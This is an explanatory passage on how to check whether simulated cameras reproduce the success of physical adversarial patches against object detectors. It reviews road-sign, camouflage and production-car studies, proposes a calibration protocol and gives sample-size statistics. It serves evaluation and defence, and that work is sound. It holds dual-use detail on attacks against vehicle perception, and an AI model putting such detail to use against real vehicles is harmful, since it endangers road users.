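Measurements of how closely simulated patches match real ones are stronger evidence, but they don't settle the question either. In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues placed digital patches on 14,651 road signs in real street photographs, matching each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and compared the rendered patches with the photographed ones. With the best lighting method, the root-mean-square difference in pixel values was 0.11, or about 28 steps out of 255 if full brightness is 1. This check covers only the patch's position and colours,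 so it cannot show whether a detector would respond to the rendered and printed patches in the same way.

Their other results show how much attack success can differ between two sets of images that a detector otherwise handles equally well. One set contains the realistic signs, and the other, simpler set contains standard drawings of signs pasted onto street backgrounds. The attack figures are for the smallest patch, which is 10 inches square.

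| Detector | Unpatched signs missed, simple test | Unpatched signs missed, realistic test | Attack success, simple test | Attack success, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.8% | 20.2% | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 17.0% | 17.1% | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 12.7% | 12.8% | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The detectors missed almost the same share of unpatched signs in both tests, but attack success differed by 29 to 50 percentage points. Both tests were digital, so the gap comes from the signs, lighting and angles, not from a camera.

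How much a small camera error matters depends on how close the attack is to failing. Suppose the detector's score for attacked objects varies from image to image along a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the average score lies *m* below the detection threshold. The attack success rate *A* is then:

$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose the simulated camera makes every score too low by a quarter of *s*. The simulation then gives a success rate of 60% for a patch whose true rate is 50%, and 99% for a patch whose true rate is 98%. The same error in sharpness or noise can therefore shift the simulated success rate by 10 percentage points for one patch and 1 point for another, so no fixed limit on the measured errors guarantees the right attack result.

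Matching attack results can also mislead if researchers check nothing else. A simulated camera with too little blur and too much noise might give the right success rate for one patch because the errors cancel out, but they might not cancel for another patch or on a darker street. It is therefore safer to calibrate the simulated camera on test charts, then compare simulated and real attack results that were not used in the calibration.

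### What physical tests have compared

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports camouflage results from both CARLA and a physical test. An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Detectors | Success in CARLA | Physical success | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used to make the camouflage | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.1 points |
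| Convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.3 points |
| Vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.4 points |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to CARLA scenes that did not match the real ones. The physical test also replaced the virtual car with a 1:18 scale model and the virtual texture with printed film, and the paper's description of the test does not specify the camera or the number of images. The camera could therefore have caused anywhere from none to all of the drop. It might also have strengthened the attack, as added image processing did in most of the digital tests by Wei and colleagues. In that case, the other changes weakened the attack by more than the total drop.

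Chance may also have affected the results. If each photograph gave one yes-or-no result, the test would have needed about 70 to 90 independent photographs for drops of this size to exceed the 95% margin of error.

A scale model can change the camera effects. At 1:18, a distance of 83 cm represents 15 metres. If a fixed-focus camera with the 2.9 mm f/2 lens from the earlier examples were focused at infinity, it would blur each point of the model into a disc 1.7 pixels across, compared with 0.1 pixels for a full-size car at 15 metres. A camera that refocuses on the model would avoid this blur.

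*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested patches with a real camera, an iPhone 15 Pro recording 720p video at 30 frames per second from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The longest stretch of video in which the detector missed the pedestrian was 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, with the paper's own patch and 5 to 12 frames with three older patches.

That measure depends on the car's speed as well as on the patch. At 7 km/h, the car covers about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds. At 40 km/h, it would cover that distance in 0.4 seconds, or 12 frames, so a patch that worked equally well at every distance would score much lower. The 69 frames also come from a single stretch of one approach, so they count as one observation rather than 69.

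For *MotionPatch*, Wang and colleagues filmed a walking pedestrian. YOLOv5 detected the pedestrian in 25.4% of frames at night and 7.5% by day, so it missed the pedestrian in 74.6% and 92.5% of frames. The attack's success rate in the main simulated test was 84.95%, so the simulation seems to exaggerate the attack compared with the night video and understate it compared with the day video. The main paper doesn't name the camera or give a vehicle speed.

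D'Urso and colleagues had better control of the camera. They calibrated the one on their small self-driving car and applied the same lens distortion to their training images. They recorded each view for 15 seconds, with the car and the stop sign stationary and 30 to 90 cm apart. Without a patch, the detector's average confidence was 0.71 at 38 cm and 0.85 at 45 cm. This difference of 0.14 is larger than many of the patch effects they measured, so a mismatch of a few centimetres between the real and simulated views could be mistaken for a camera effect.

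### Tests on production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues drove a car with built-in sign recognition past printed speed-limit signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the adversarial signs fooled the system, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% applies to a preselected set of signs. The researchers first showed about 1,500 patterns on a television screen, 7 to 15 metres from a camera. They kept about 100 that fooled a research classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the normal sign correctly. They chose the signs to print from these 100, and most of the printed signs then failed on the road. The road test used a different recognition system, a different camera, and printed signs instead of a glowing screen. The researchers had no access to the car camera's images, so they could not separate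 the effects of these changes.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) in bright daylight, starting about 50 metres from the sign, and repeated each set-up three times. The attacks succeeded in every run in 2 of the 30 set-ups and in no run in the other 28. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against research models other than the ones used to make the attacks.

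Part of this gap may arise because cars keep detected signs in memory. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after the researchers had hidden it, and dropped it only once the car had passed the spot. A hiding attack on such a car fails if the system recognises the sign even once during the approach. On six research detectors, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% across all distances, but only 12.6% by a measure that accounts for this memory. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth car showed no such memory and still recognised the stop sign in all six attack set-ups.

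The two studies also score a car that displays no sign in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues count it as a successful attack because their attack is meant to hide the sign, while Morgulis and colleagues count it as a failed attack because they consider ignoring an adversarial sign a valid way for the car to deal with it. A simulated test can predict a physical result only if both use the same rule for success.

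Neither study can show what the camera contributed, because researchers can see only a sealed system's final decision. The fluorescent-ink test by Yuan and colleagues is closer to what a camera comparison needs. They ran research detectors on footage from a Tesla's own cameras, and researchers can run the same detectors on simulated images.

### How to isolate the camera

The test has to use the same scene for the real and simulated car cameras, and a virtual copy of a street never matches the real one exactly. Researchers can instead feed the simulated camera a photograph of the real scene taken with a sharper, higher-resolution camera. To make this reference image, they would merge several exposures into one linear image without clipped highlights. The real car camera would photograph the same view from the same position.

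The test could run as follows:

1. Mount the printed pattern on the object. For comparison, prepare a plain print and a random-noise print of the same size, and photograph the object without any print.
2. Calibrate the simulated camera on test charts at the exposure times and gains that the real camera will use. Fix all its settings before running any attack.
3. Photograph every view with the reference camera and the car camera, at several distances and several measured light levels.
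4. Process the reference images with no camera effects, with each effect alone, with all but one, and with all of them together.
5. Run the same detector on all the images and apply the same rule for success.
6. Repeat the test with a second car camera that has a different lens, sensor or ISP, and change only the calibration.

The reference camera must resolve finer detail than the car camera, or its own blur will add to the simulated blur. The two cameras also have different colour filters, so the researchers need to convert the reference camera's colours using a chart photographed with both. The comparison tests the camera model and these conversions together.

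A reference camera on a tripod cannot record the motion blur seen by a camera on a moving car, so the researchers can move it along the car's path in small steps and average the linear images. At 20 m/s, a car travels 40 cm during a 20 ms exposure, so eight images about 5 cm apart would cover that distance. The car then has to drive the same path at full speed, with markers on the road to show where its camera took each frame.

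Switching effects on one at a time misses how they influence each other. Sharpening, for example, partly offsets blur. With six effects, the settings in step 4 produce 14 versions of each image, and covering every combination takes 64. All versions use the same reference photographs, so the extra ones require only more computing time.

Once the simulated camera works on the reference photographs, researchers can apply it to a virtual copy of the scene. This separates camera errors from scene errors, as in these invented results:

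| Scene | Camera | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | No camera effects | 78% |
| Virtual | Full simulated camera | 74% |
| Reference photographs | Full simulated camera | 63% |
| Real | Car camera | 60% |

Without camera effects, the simulated result is 18 points too high. Adding the camera effects removes 4 points, replacing the virtual scene with photographs removes 11, and the remaining 3 come from errors in the camera model or the reference photographs. Liu and colleagues had only one simulated result and one real result for each group of detectors, so they could not divide their drop among these causes.

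The test should compare simulated and real results separately at each distance and light level. If a simulation's results are 20 points too high at 10 metres and 20 points too low at 40 metres, its average can still match the real one.

The second camera is used to test whether the simulation can predict how the attack's success rate changes between cameras. If the attack succeeds in 60% of cases with one real camera and 35% with the other, the rates for the two simulated cameras should also differ by about 25 points. Both simulated cameras view the same scene, so errors in modeling it should largely cancel out in the difference. Wei and colleagues found gaps between cameras that would be large enough for this test.

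### How many trials the test needs

A success rate from a small test can be far from the true rate. For *n* independent trials with a measured success rate *p̂*, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0–56% |
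| 3 of 3 | 44–100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| 7 of 20 | 18–57% |
| 192 of 384 | 45–55% |

In the six-camera experiment, AdvPatch's results were 7 of 20 with the Canon and 0 of 20 with the iPhone. The intervals for these results do not overlap, which suggests a real difference. However, this is the largest gap among the 15 pairs of cameras, and each camera's 20 photographs came from only four sessions.

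Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably not have changed their results, since all three runs of each set-up agreed and the car had several chances to recognise the sign in each run. That is plausible, but an attack that failed three times out of three could still have a true success rate of up to 56%. Hingun and colleagues similarly consider physical patch tests in general too small for statistical conclusions.

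The number of trials needed for a margin of error *d* is largest when the true rate *p* is 50%. For a margin of 5 points:

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours for 42 runs with one car, partly because they had to change the signs by hand. At that pace, 384 runs for a single combination of distance, light and pattern would take more than 18 hours, and the daylight would change in the meantime.

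Video seems to offer an easy way out, because one approach can provide 100 frames. But neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so they usually succeed or fail together. If each approach provides *k* frames, and the results of two frames from the same approach have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* frames are worth only this many independent trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

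With 40 approaches of 100 frames each and a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same approach, the 4,000 frames provide about as much information as 79 independent trials. Reaching the equivalent of 384 independent trials would take 194 approaches. Recording more frames per approach hardly helps, because at this correlation even an endless video of one approach provides no more information than two independent trials. Researchers can estimate the correlation from a small pilot test.

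A thousand photographs of three patches can give precise results for those three, but they provide little evidence of how well the simulation would predict results for a fourth.

Matched pairs reduce the number of trials. If the real and simulated tests use unrelated views, each needs about 768 independent trials to measure the difference between them to within 5 points. If both use the same views, only the pairs that disagree affect the measured difference. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the attack succeeds only in simulation, *c* the number in which it succeeds only in reality, and *n* the number of all pairs. The difference and its approximate 95% interval are:

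$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If 20% of the pairs disagree, about 307 independent pairs give a margin of 5 points. If only 10% disagree, about 154 are enough.

### Setting the tolerance in advance

Finding no significant difference between the simulated and real cameras does not show that they agree. Suppose a study tests 40 attacks both in simulation and in reality, and five succeed only in simulation while three succeed only in reality. The simulated success rate is 5 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 19. This difference is not significant, but the simulated rate could still be 19 points too high.

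A better test sets a tolerance first and accepts the simulated camera only if the whole interval lies within it. If 36 of 300 pairs succeed only in simulation and 24 only in reality, the difference is 4 points and the interval runs from −1 to 9. The camera passes with a tolerance of 10 points, but with a tolerance of 5 the result is undecided and the researchers need more pairs.

The acceptable error depends on how the result will be used. Suppose a manufacturer will redesign its detector if an attack succeeds in more than 20% of cases, and the simulation gives 12%. An error of up to 8 points would not change that decision. If the simulated success rates of two patches differ by 6 points, ranking them requires an error of less than 3 points for each, because one rate could be too high and the other too low.

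Variation in the real test's results also limits how small the tolerance can usefully be. If the success rate changes by 6 points when researchers repeat the test with the same camera on another day, they need more sessions to confirm agreement to within 3 points. They can estimate this variation by repeating part of the real test before choosing the tolerance.

Each distance and light level needs its own tolerance, which can be looser than the one for the average. If the tolerance is 15 points and 20% of pairs disagree, 34 pairs give a margin of error of about 15 points, so the simulated camera would pass only if the measured difference were almost zero. With 100 pairs, the margin is about 9 points, and the camera could pass with a measured difference of up to about 6.

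Before seeing any attack results, the researchers should write down the tolerances, the rule for success, the detector, the number of approaches and which images they will exclude, such as those in which the detector misses the object even without a pattern. If they later adjust the simulated camera to improve the match, they need to test it again on new photographs.
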